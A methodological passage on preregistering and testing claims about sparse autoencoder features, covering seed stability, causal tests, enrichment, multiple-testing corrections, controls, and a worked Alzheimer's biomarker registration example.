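Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines the activations it responds to, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched features one to one across each pair of autoencoders, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, to maximize the overall similarity between matched directions. They counted a feature as shared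 if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (1 means that two directions are identical, 0 that they are at right angles).

By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160m and 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features look sensible. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest available match responded to stray characters inside longer words. Older autoencoder designs shared more features, and earlier work on GPT-2 had found over 90% shared, so the figures depend on how the autoencoders are built and trained.

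Good performance does not guarantee that features will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million pieces of text. The autoencoder trained on 5 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full version, but only 2% of its features closely matched the full version's. At 50 million, 29% did. The paper also proves that the features will converge as data grow if the training objective has a single best set of features and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima in which training can stop.

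Instability across seeds does not refute a feature's label. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others that partly supports treating unstable features as noise. It found that these features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of directions that do recur as groups. But Jedryszek and Crook found exceptions. Feature 1553, three other zinc features and one feature for a well-known enzyme motif all had low stability across seeds, and their groups did not recur either, yet all five labels passed a check against protein databases. Five features are too few to settle whether unstable features are generally noise.

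A registration should identify the exact autoencoder file, ideally with a checksum, and state whether the claim covers only that autoencoder or also others of its kind. A claim that one feature in the file is active at zinc-binding sites can be true regardless of what autoencoders trained with other seeds learn. If the claim is that any autoencoder of this kind will find a zinc feature in Boltz-1, it also covers autoencoders nobody has trained yet, so the registration needs a rule for matching features across autoencoders and a threshold for counting the prediction as successful.

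Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, fixed such a pass mark in advance. Working with networks that process images, Li removed a feature, then separately removed its match from another seed's autoencoder, and compared how the network's output changed:

error = Σ ‖change from match − change from feature‖² / Σ ‖change from feature‖²

The sums run over the test images, and a pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the original change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the worst setting, 512 pairs had a cosine above 0.7 on both directions, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's standard, but 208 of them still failed. So similar directions do not guarantee similar effects. The pass rate also depends on the bound. The 12% would have been 7.5% with a bound of 0.1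 and 16% with a bound of 0.5.

### Three claims about one feature

Suppose a feature in a language model is labelled "favourable film review". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes three possible claims about such a feature. The feature may predict whether a review is favourable, it may let someone steer the model towards praise, or the model may use it to judge the review, and each claim needs its own test.

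| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts the property | Compare its activity with the property on unseen examples, including difficult near misses | Whether the output depends on it |
| Changing the feature changes the output | Edit the feature alone and compare the result with equally large edits elsewhere | Whether the network relies on it when nobody interferes |
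| The network uses the feature | Set it to values that real inputs produce, and check that the effect travels by the predicted route | Whether it matters on other kinds of input |

Testing whether a feature predicts favourable reviews requires no intervention, but it does require a baseline. If a probe trained on the raw activations with the same examples predicts them better than the feature, the autoencoder adds nothing for that purpose. The feature can also predict favourable reviews for an uninteresting reason, for example because they are longer in the sample.

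To test the effect of a change, the researcher has to alter the feature and nothing else. An autoencoder only approximates the activations *x*, so if she rebuilds *x* from its features after the edit, she also discards everything the autoencoder missed, and that loss may alter the output by itself. The safer edit adds only the difference to the original activations:

new x = x + (new f − old f) · d

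Here *f* is how strongly the feature is active and *d* is its direction.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how badly a feature's associations can predict the effect of deleting it. They deleted single features from language models and tried to predict whether the probability of the right answer would rise or fall. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the activations, had the right sign in 91–97% of the cases with any effect. Predictions from a probe, fitted to how the feature and the output varied together over ordinary prompts, had the right sign in 17–35%, which is worse than chance. Part of the reason may be that the probe read only the last position in the prompt, so it implied no change for features that are inactive there. In one example, which Guo and colleagues selected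 afterwards, deleting the feature most strongly associated with the answer to "In Turkey, people commonly speak" had little effect, but deleting the one ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403.

Some features that match a concept have no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) calls these features causally inert. In its small-scale experiments, up to 77% of the features recovered by correlation were inert in a degraded autoencoder, compared with 9% in an excellent one.

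Editing a direction can change a network's output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain how this patching illusion, found by Makelov and others, arises, and it can be reproduced with two numbers. Suppose *u* is +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, but no later layer uses it. Suppose *v* is 0 on every real review, but a later layer would turn a positive *v* into praise. A researcher picks the direction halfway between *u* and *v* and copies its value from a favourable review into an unfavourable one. Both numbers go up by one, so (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and the network outputs praise when it should output criticism. The direction predicts sentiment and changing it changes the output, but the network doesn't use it on real reviews, because *v* is always 0 there.

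A registered claim that the model uses a feature should therefore specify how the feature affects the output. The researcher might predict that a particular later component reads the feature, that blocking this component removes most of the effect, and that the effect appears at activation values found in real reviews. The registration should also address the possibility that another part of the network compensates when the feature is removed. Otherwise the researcher can explain away any null result by claiming that this happened.

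### How a label becomes a prediction

Jedryszek and Crook turned feature labels into predictions by splitting them into two parts. They took 17 features for which a language model could reliably pick out an example that did not belong. In a separate request, the same model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. Most labels named a kind of residue and a context, as in "glycine in loop regions". Before calculating any results, the researchers decided by hand which amino acids the residue part referred to and which database category matched the context.

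All 17 residue claims passed, as expected, because the model that wrote the labels had seen which residues the feature was active on. The context claims were riskier, and 11 of the 16 testable ones passed. One label named no context, and parts of four others referred to things the databases did not record, such as whether a residue sits inside a cell membrane.

For the context claims, the researchers calculated an enrichment:

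enrichment = share in the context among residues of the named kind on which the feature is active / share in the context among all residues of the named kind

When feature 1553 was active on a histidine or cysteine, that residue was at a zinc-binding site 70% of the time, compared with about 5% for all histidines and cysteines, so the enrichment was 13. A claim passed if the 95% interval for its enrichment lay entirely above 1. The table lists six of the 16 claims.

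| Label | Enrichment | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif of enzymes | 114 | 68–178 | Holds |
| Zinc coordination (feature 1553) | 13.0 | 9.2–18.1 | Holds |
| Glycine in loop regions | 1.13 | 1.07–1.19 | Holds |
| Glutamate at the start of a helix | 1.95 | 0.70–3.47 | Fails |
| Tyrosine at the edge of a disordered region | 1.29 | 0.27–2.76 | Fails |
| Proline at structural boundaries | 0.94 | 0.92–0.95 | Fails |

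The result of this formula depends heavily on the comparison group. If the group had been all residues, the enrichment for the HRD motif would have been 4,516, mostly because the feature picks out histidines. The proline claim would have passed under the same comparison. If researchers register only "enriched at structural boundaries" without naming the comparison group, they can decide the outcome later by choosing one.

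The verdicts also group together different kinds of results. The glutamate and tyrosine claims failed because the features were active on only seven and four residues in the predicted context, too few to tell whether the claims are true. The data contradict the proline claim, whose whole interval lies below 1. Among the successes, the glycine feature favours loops by only 13%, and few biologists would say it detects loops.

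### Direction, size and falsifier

A researcher can avoid such mixtures by also specifying in advance the direction of the effect (whether the outcome should rise or fall) and her best guess at its size. She would also specify the smallest effect of interest, below which the claim would not matter even if true; the falsifier, which is the result that would count as refuting the claim; and any expected nulls, which are comparisons in which the claim predicts no meaningful effect.

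Suppose the network that predicts broods from birdsong has a feature, number 88, for the short buzzing note. A weak prediction might read:

> Feature 88 responds to the buzzing note and influences the predicted number of chicks.

Almost any result would fit this. The prediction could go up or down by any amount, and the feature could respond to a dozen other sounds as well. A strong wording of the same idea leaves much less room:

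> In held-out recordings with the note, setting feature 88 to zero will lower the predicted number of chicks by about 0.4 on average. The smallest fall of interest is 0.2. The claim fails if the 95% interval for the fall lies entirely below 0.2. In recordings of other sounds at the same pitch, the same edit will change the prediction by less than 0.05.

If the interval for the fall runs from 0.25 to 0.45, the result supports the claim. An interval from 0.03 to 0.12 refutes it, even though the effect is statistically significant, because the fall is too small to matter. An interval from 0.1 to 0.4 is inconclusive. The expected null guards against the feature responding to pitch rather than buzzing. It also needs a numerical limit, because otherwise a small, noisy test that finds nothing will look like a success.

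The smallest effect of interest should come from outside the data. If moving the microphone a few metres changes the predicted brood by 0.2, a smaller effect of the note would hardly matter. The researcher also has to check that the effect she requires is possible. In Jedryszek and Crook's results, requiring the whole interval for enrichment to lie above 1.5 would cut the 11 successful context claims to seven and remove the glycine claim. But about 60% of all glycines are in loops, so even a perfect loop detector could only reach an enrichment of about 1.7. The proline feature was active on 86.5% of all prolines, which capped its enrichment at 1.16, so it could not have met that threshold. For contexts this common, a difference in percentage points is a better measure.

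### A claim about Alzheimer's disease

The same fields work for a claim about the world. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a study with Prima Mente, which trains networks on biological data. They studied fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Most DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs (the units of DNA length) wrap around the core of a spool and about 20 more are held beside it. This is why the most common fragment length in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs.

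Prima Mente trained its network, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a chemical mark on one. It then trained a classifier on top of the network to detect Alzheimer's disease in blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's last layer and used gradients to find the features that mattered most to the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. The team had expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical mark on DNA already linked to the disease.

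So far, the finding is a claim about the network. To test the idea without it, the team calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 candidates selected in at least 90% of the samples. A simple regression on these 11 achieved an AUROC of 0.78 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.95) on 25 people from a separate group, the OPTIMA cohort.

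AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the model gave the patient the higher score in about 122 of them.

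This result comes from a separate cohort, so it is better evidence than a good score on the original 81 people, but its interval runs from barely useful to excellent. Goodfire reports that fragment length generalised better than methylation, which reached only 0.55 (interval 0.29 to 0.79). That ranking is uncertain because the two intervals overlap, and a test on 25 people with so wide an interval does not rule out a signal in methylation. The model did no better than chance on a set of people with Parkinson's disease (0.51, interval 0.41 to 0.62), which suggests that it does not simply detect any brain disease.

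The team ranked the regions against one another within each person, so a change that shortened every fragment equally would leave the rankings nearly unchanged. The result therefore suggests that fragment lengths are distributed differently across regions of the genome in people with Alzheimer's. It does not show that their DNA fragments are shorter overall.

Other causes could produce such a pattern. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, found that fragment sizes change with age, both overall and along the genome. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* found that patients had relatively more fragments of 300–400 base pairs than healthy people. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* links fragment patterns to the chronic injury and inflammation that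 accompany many diseases of old age. The patients and healthy people among the 81 were similar in age and sex, but Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track a confounder. Goodfire writes in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* that the biomarkers are still undergoing experimental validation and that a publication will follow.

The entry below shows what a follow-up could register. It is this reference's own illustration, not a document from either company.

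| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim about the world | Fragment lengths in specific regions of the genome differ between people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people of the same age |
| Source of the claim | The 81 Oxford and 25 OPTIMA participants, none of whom may take part again |
| Measurement | The published 11 combinations of region and measure, with the original ranking code and regression weights, identified by checksum and not refitted |
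| Participants | People aged 65 to 85 from a hospital that supplied neither earlier cohort, with each patient matched to a healthy person by sex and by age within two years |
| Exclusions | A stroke or a cancer diagnosis in the past five years |
| Diagnosis | Made under named clinical criteria by doctors who have not seen the DNA results |
| Laboratory | Every batch contains patients and healthy people, and technicians do not know which is which |
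| Direction and size | Patients score higher, with an AUROC of about 0.70 |
| Smallest effect of interest | An AUROC of 0.60 |
| Support | The 95% interval lies wholly above 0.60 |
| Falsifier | The 95% interval lies wholly below 0.60 |
| Expected null: Parkinson's | The AUROC for Parkinson's patients against healthy people has an interval wholly between 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Expected null: age | Among healthy people, the AUROC for the older half against the younger half has an interval wholly between 0.40 and 0.60 |
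| Outside the claim | How Pleiades works, and why the fragments differ |

The predicted AUROC is lower than 0.78 because first estimates from small groups tend to shrink when a study is repeated, as they did in the study of male and female retinas. The original result would count as undecided under these rules because its interval starts at 0.56. The original Parkinson's result would also narrowly miss its limit, at 0.62. A follow-up therefore needs enough people to make both intervals much narrower, and the analysis plan has to include that number.

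Freezing the 11 measurements matters most. If the team registered only that "fragment length is associated with Alzheimer's disease", it could test all 2,478 candidates again and expect about 124 to pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance. If it refitted the regression in the new hospital, it could find a signal unrelated to the original one.

A claim that Pleiades relies on fragment length would need a separate entry. It would list the nine features by autoencoder file and index, state the predicted drop in the classifier's AUROC from removing them, and compare that drop with the effect of removing nine similarly active control features.

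## Choosing the test data and planning the analysis

The researcher has to decide which population her claim covers before she can choose test data. More recordings of the males she has already recorded are enough to test a claim about those males, but she has to visit other woods if her claim extends to them. Her choice of population also determines what counts as one independent observation, or unit of replication. The number of units, often far smaller than the number of data points, limits how precise the test can be.

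### The population and its units

| The claim covers | One unit is | The test needs |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings of the same males | A recording | Later recordings of those males |
| Other males in the same woods | A male | Males absent from the exploration data |
| Other woods | A wood | Several new woods |
| Other networks of the same design | A training run | Networks trained from new random seeds |

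Suppose the researcher has 1,000 held-out recordings, 20 from each of 50 males, and wants to know whether males that sing the buzzing note raise more chicks. Each male has one brood, so she has 50 observations of brood size, not 1,000. Other quantities, such as the fall in the predicted number of chicks when she sets a feature to zero, vary between recordings of one male, though usually less than between males. For these she can estimate an effective sample size:

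effective number = number of recordings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of recordings per male and ρ is the correlation between recordings of the same male. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.5, her 1,000 recordings give about as much information as 95 independent ones. If she treats all 1,000 as independent, her confidence interval will be less than a third of the correct width.

The same applies to passages by one author and to patients from one hospital. Three hundred patients from a single new hospital can test a claim about that hospital's patients, but they count as one unit when testing a claim about hospitals in general.

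When the claim covers other networks, each trained network counts as one unit, however much text the researcher runs through it. She also has to say in what respect the networks should agree. Trott (2025) lists five possibilities in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Components in two networks might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same layer, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights.

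Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token. He trained 36 networks, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, and measured them at 16 points in training. The heads appeared at about the same time in all the networks, after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single curve of training time explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest networks, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A registered prediction of when such heads appear would probably hold for a new seed, but a prediction that they appear in layer 3 could easily fail.

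Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test whether the networks rely on those heads. His seeds shared a design and training data, so the results are weak evidence about other families of models. Nine seeds is also a small sample. Even if all nine have a certain head, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the share of seeds with that head is only 72%. To show with the same confidence that more than 90% of seeds have it, a researcher would need to find it in 29 out of 29 seeds.

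Most developers release only one version of each network, so a researcher will often have to restrict her claim to that network. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a registered test in which two open models of one type scored explanations of 400 neurons, and both did worse than GPT-4. The paper similarly draws no conclusion about that type of model in general, because two models are too few to represent it, even though 400 neurons are a reasonable sample.

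### How many patients does an AUROC need?

The AUROC of 0.78 in the Alzheimer's study came from 25 people. To plan a larger test, the researcher can use a formula that Hanley and McNeil (1982) published in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*. For an expected AUROC of *A*, with n₁ patients and n₂ healthy people, the standard error is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

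where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random patients both score higher than one random healthy person, and Q₂ the probability that one patient scores higher than two healthy people. The formula needs them because each person appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

With *A* = 0.78 and 65 people in each group, the calculation runs as follows:

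1. A² = 0.6084, Q₁ = 0.78/1.22 = 0.6393, and Q₂ = 1.2168/1.78 = 0.6836.
2. The numerator is 0.1716 + 64 × 0.0309 + 64 × 0.0752, or about 6.96.
3. Dividing by 65 × 65 gives 0.00165, and the square root is 0.0406.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, and 1.96 × 0.0406 = 0.08.

Testing 65 patients and 65 healthy people should give an interval of about 0.70 to 0.86 for the AUROC. That may be precise enough to describe the biomarker, but not to show that its AUROC exceeds 0.70. The lower end of the interval would be above 0.70 only if the estimate were above 0.78, which would happen about half the time if 0.78 were the true value.

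To succeed 80% of the time, the researcher has to allow for an estimate 0.84 standard errors below the true value, since 80% of estimates will be no lower than that. The lower end of the interval is another 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, so the gap of 0.08 between 0.78 and 0.70 must be at least 2.80 standard errors. The standard error can therefore be at most 0.0286. With about 130 people in each group, the formula gives (0.1716 + 129 × 0.1061)/16,900 = 0.00082, whose square root is 0.0286.

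Other defensible conventions give larger numbers. The worked example in MedCalc's *Sample size calculation*, the help page of a statistics program, matches a version that calculates part of the standard error at the value to be excluded, which requires about 155 people per group. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute, recommends 90% power for confirmatory studies, which by the steps above requires about 175. The researcher should register the convention along with the number. If she has fewer than 46 patients, she can't bring the half-width down to 0.08, however many healthy people she recruits.

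The assumed AUROC matters more than any of these choices. If the true value is 0.74, a study with 130 people per group has only about a one in four chance of showing that it exceeds 0.70. Later estimates tend to be lower than the first, so planning for a lower value is safer.

### Ten thousand features, twenty real effects

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, and 20 of them really are related to some outcome. A researcher tests each of the 10,000 at a threshold of 0.05 with 80% power.

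- Of the 9,980 unrelated features, 5% pass by chance, or 499.
- Of the 20 related ones, 80% pass, or 16.

About 97% of the 515 features that pass are false positives. Jacob Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* gives a more favorable example, with 100 real effects and perfect power, in which 83% of the discoveries are still false.

If she tests the 515 features again on new data, still without a correction, about 25 false features and 13 true ones will pass. Two thirds of her findings will still be wrong, although each will have passed two tests on independent data. "Replicated on held-out data" therefore means little unless she also reports how many features entered the second test.

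The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 515 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/515, or about 0.0001, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. The correction works however the features depend on one another, but it misses many true effects. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false results among those that pass. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *i* whose p-value is at most (*i*/515) × 0.10. Every feature up to that rank passes, at a false discovery rate of 10%.

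The table shows roughly what to expect from the second test if it is as large as the first and all real effects are equally strong.

| Method in the second test | True features that pass | False features that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13 | 25 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 5 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | 0.05 |

A researcher who wants a shortlist for further work might choose the middle row. If she plans to announce a single feature as a discovery, she needs the protection of the last row. She can recover the lost power with more data. Keeping 80% power with a Bonferroni correction over 515 features takes about 2.9 times the sample needed for a single frozen claim, which requires no correction. This is a strong reason to take few claims into the final test. *PROMPT* (2026), a registered protocol for testing the components of prompts for clinical AI, made only three planned comparisons.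 The differences ranged from 47 to 90 percentage points, and all three easily passed a Bonferroni threshold.

Features often overlap, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary and can undermine the guarantee behind the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Carlson's paper therefore uses a method that limits the chance of *k* or more false positives, with *k* fixed in advance. It repeatedly reweights the data at random, recalculates all the test statistics together and records the *k*-th largest. The 95th percentile of these values becomes the first threshold. Recalculating the statistics together preserves their correlations, so near-duplicate features count as little more than one test. The mathematics holds only for small *k*. Carlson suggests trying the method on placebo data, such as randomly assigned treatments, to check whether the chosen *k* allows too many false positives.

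### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. The copies correlate with one another as the originals do, but carry no information about the outcome beyond what the originals already contain. The researcher fits one regression to all the originals and copies, then calculates for each feature

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the copy|

A feature with nothing to add is as likely to get a negative *W* as a positive one. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidents. She selects features with *W* at or above a threshold *t*, using the smallest *t* at which

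(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ target false discovery rate

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to 4,096 film review sentences and the 512 most active features of an autoencoder on Pythia-70M. With a target of 10%, the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had an equally extreme negative value, since 12/129 is 0.093.

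The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features were normally distributed, but sparse features are zero most of the time and never negative, so the method may miss its 10% target. He also overstates the result by calling the unselected 75% noise, because a feature can go unselected when the test lacks power. Knockoffs involve random draws, so a plan should fix the random seed or state how to combine several draws.

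### Watching results as they arrive

A researcher who fixes the sample size in advance also commits to waiting for the full sample before testing. If she instead tests after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, she will get a false positive about 19% of the time when there is no real effect. Some tests remain valid however often she checks the results.

In one possible test, a reader sees pairs of passages and uses only a feature's label to pick the passage in each pair that activates the feature. If the label is useless, the reader will be right half the time. The researcher expects the reader to be right 70% of the time. She starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 after each correct answer and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after each wrong one. With a useless label, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the probability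 that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. She can therefore check the score after every pair and stop once it reaches 20. If the reader is right 70% of the time, that will take about 40 pairs on average.

The researcher still has to fix the multipliers and the stopping score in her plan, and state when she will give up. A large fixed sample is simpler for tests that only require running more text through a network. Continuous monitoring makes more sense when each observation requires a patient's blood sample or an expert's time.

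### Controls

A small p-value means little if the null hypothesis is too easy to reject. For example, a probe that detects sentiment with 70% accuracy does far better than guessing, but a probe on a randomly initialized network might be just as accurate.

A randomised network has the same architecture as the trained network but random weights. If a method works equally well on both, the result comes from the architecture, the input or the method itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of Pythia. In many settings, explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the randomised networks as for the trained ones.

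Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder and leave the network alone. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the feature directions or their activation patterns at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the network's output, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Any registered claim that relies on such a score needs the random version's score for comparison, because 0.87 looks impressive on its own.

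The natural control for an intervention is an equally large change in a random direction. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how language models handle intermediate values in arithmetic, registered a comparison of this kind. Swapping a word produced 89% as much overlap as changing a digit, and adding random noise produced 107% as much, so the paper classed the effect as generic.

Random directions can be too easy to beat, since many barely affect a network. A matched feature is a harder control. It comes from the same layer and is active about as often and as strongly as the feature being tested, but has a different label. If removing it does the same damage, the tested feature's label doesn't explain the damage.

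Controls can be faulty. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that random directions drawn to match the spread of a network's activations became useless as controls in models with a few enormous activations, because every direction then scored like a typical one. In the same project, a positive control (a direction that should have scored high) scored lower than a random direction. The researcher should therefore run both kinds of control on exploration data before she registers them.

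### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with randomised networks into a formal test. The researcher applies her whole method to *B* randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper ran the test on BERT, an early language model from Google, using 100 randomised versions for comparison. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the randomised ones at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers of the trained network did better than the randomised networks. Much of that information is already in the numbers that represent each word before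 the first layer, and it remains after passing through random layers.

A researcher who uses this test with a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features would need almost 200,000 randomised networks to reach the threshold. She can avoid this by repeating the entire search in each randomised network and comparing her best feature with the best one found there. A single p-value then covers the whole search, and 20 networks are enough. If training 20 autoencoders takes too much compute, she can shuffle the outcome labels instead, which takes much less but tests only whether the features relate to the outcome.

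The paper sorts the field's failures into four kinds. Registration helps with some of them more than others.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What a registered analysis can do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, the sample or the number of tests | Fix the sample, the seeds and the correction in advance |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | Set a minimum fit, below which the claim fails |
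| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Name the rivals and an intervention that separates them, if anyone knows one |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | State the claim, the measurement and the control together |

Registration deals most directly with estimation error. It also makes it easier for reviewers to notice when a planned experiment measures what a probe can decode but the claim is about what the network uses. The paper adds that suitable controls address much of this problem.

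Non-identifiability is a harder problem, and the paper gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. One team claims that A alone produces the output and correctly predicts that removing B will change nothing. A rival team claims the same for B, and its prediction is also correct. Both teams could register their predictions and confirm them on any amount of new data. To separate the explanations, someone has to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which "B alone" can't explain, and setting B to 1 refutes "A alone" in the same way. The decisive intervention is obvious in this toy network, but in a large one, where redundant components may act only in certain contexts, researchers often don't know which intervention to register.

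The paper also concedes that its framework cannot stop researchers from choosing a question that favours their preferred explanation. The paper only asks them to report the choice, whereas a dated plan also shows when they made it.

### When the nulls fail and the label is still wrong

A test can reject every null control and still accept features whose labels are wrong. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often this happens. It first uses an example from physics to show why null controls are necessary. A simplified description of a system should predict its own future values. A description that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, because zero is always followed by zero, but it contains no information about the system. It passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

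For sparse autoencoders, the study used two layers in each of two Pythia models. It used 60% of the data to train the autoencoders, 20% to label the features and 20% to test the labels. Each feature's label was the next word or word fragment with the highest enrichment, meaning its frequency when the feature was active divided by its usual frequency. A feature passed if its enrichment exceeded four. Each layer had four null controls: a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 controls failed, as they should.

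The study then removed the 150 most enriched features from each layer, one at a time. If a feature helps the network predict the word in its label, removing it should harm predictions of that word more than other predictions. A feature counted as supported if the difference exceeded 1.96 standard errors and predictions of the labelled word got worse. Of the 600 features, 405 had enough data and a suitable matched control. Of those 405, 45% counted as supported, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the gap, which allows for features that share a word, is 29 to 58 percentage points.

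So enrichment is informative, but the intervention did not support more than half of the features that passed. Their labels may be wrong about what the features do, or the intervention test may miss real effects. The study checked the second possibility with positive controls, which were directions calculated to affect the labelled word. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these controls and supported 40% of the enriched features. In the larger model, many positive controls had the wrong relative effect, so its results are hard to interpret.

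The 45% also depends on the choice of intervention. When the study switched on features where they were normally inactive, 65% of them had the predicted effect. There were also only 16 nulls. Even if they were a random sample of all possible nulls, the fact that none passed would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to 17%.

A registered intervention test needs its own positive control and a minimum detection rate on that control. If the detection rate falls below the minimum, the researcher will not count the test's failures against the claim.

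### Deciding in advance what counts

In the last part of the plan, the researcher assigns a verdict to every possible result. She can judge an AUROC against 0.70 by the same interval rule as in the Alzheimer's entry, but she should check how likely support, refutation and no verdict are. With 130 people in each group, she has an 80% chance of support if the true AUROC is 0.78, and a similar chance of refutation if it is about 0.60. If the true AUROC is exactly 0.70, she will get no verdict 95% of the time.

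Some plans have no verdict for inconclusive results. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of fast decision-making programs, registered numerical conditions for "failure" and "strong success" and called every other outcome "partial success". A new program failed if the lower end of the interval for its improvement was zero or less, so a promising but imprecise result would have counted as a failure, just as a clear setback would.

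Other studies separate the two. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), on models that predict a robot's movements, labelled one comparison "underpowered" because the difference was smaller than the test could reliably detect. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* labelled a gain of 6.4 percentage points "unclear" because it fell short of the registered threshold of 8.25, and called another result "unscorable" after a sanity check failed. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), on sign errors in mathematics, set a numerical threshold for each prediction and tested each prediction once on the held-out data.

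The rule also has to specify how to combine data. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) required a gain of at least 15 percentage points on held-out problems. For one model, three training methods met this requirement when the researchers pooled the random seeds, but four met it when they analyzed a single seed. The researchers could not test another hypothesis because one group contained fewer than three observations. A plan can set a minimum group size and state what happens if a group falls below it.

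When a claim depends on several comparisons, the plan should cover their combinations. For the birdsong feature, whose removal should lower the predicted number of chicks by at least 0.2, the researcher might register these rules, applied from the top:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The test misses too many positive controls | No verdict |
| The interval for the fall lies wholly below 0.2 | Refuted |
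| The interval for the fall lies wholly above 0.2, and the fall exceeds that from matched features by a registered margin | Supported |
| The interval for the fall lies wholly above 0.2, but the excess over matched features is clearly below that margin | Effect supported, label refuted |
| Anything else | No verdict |

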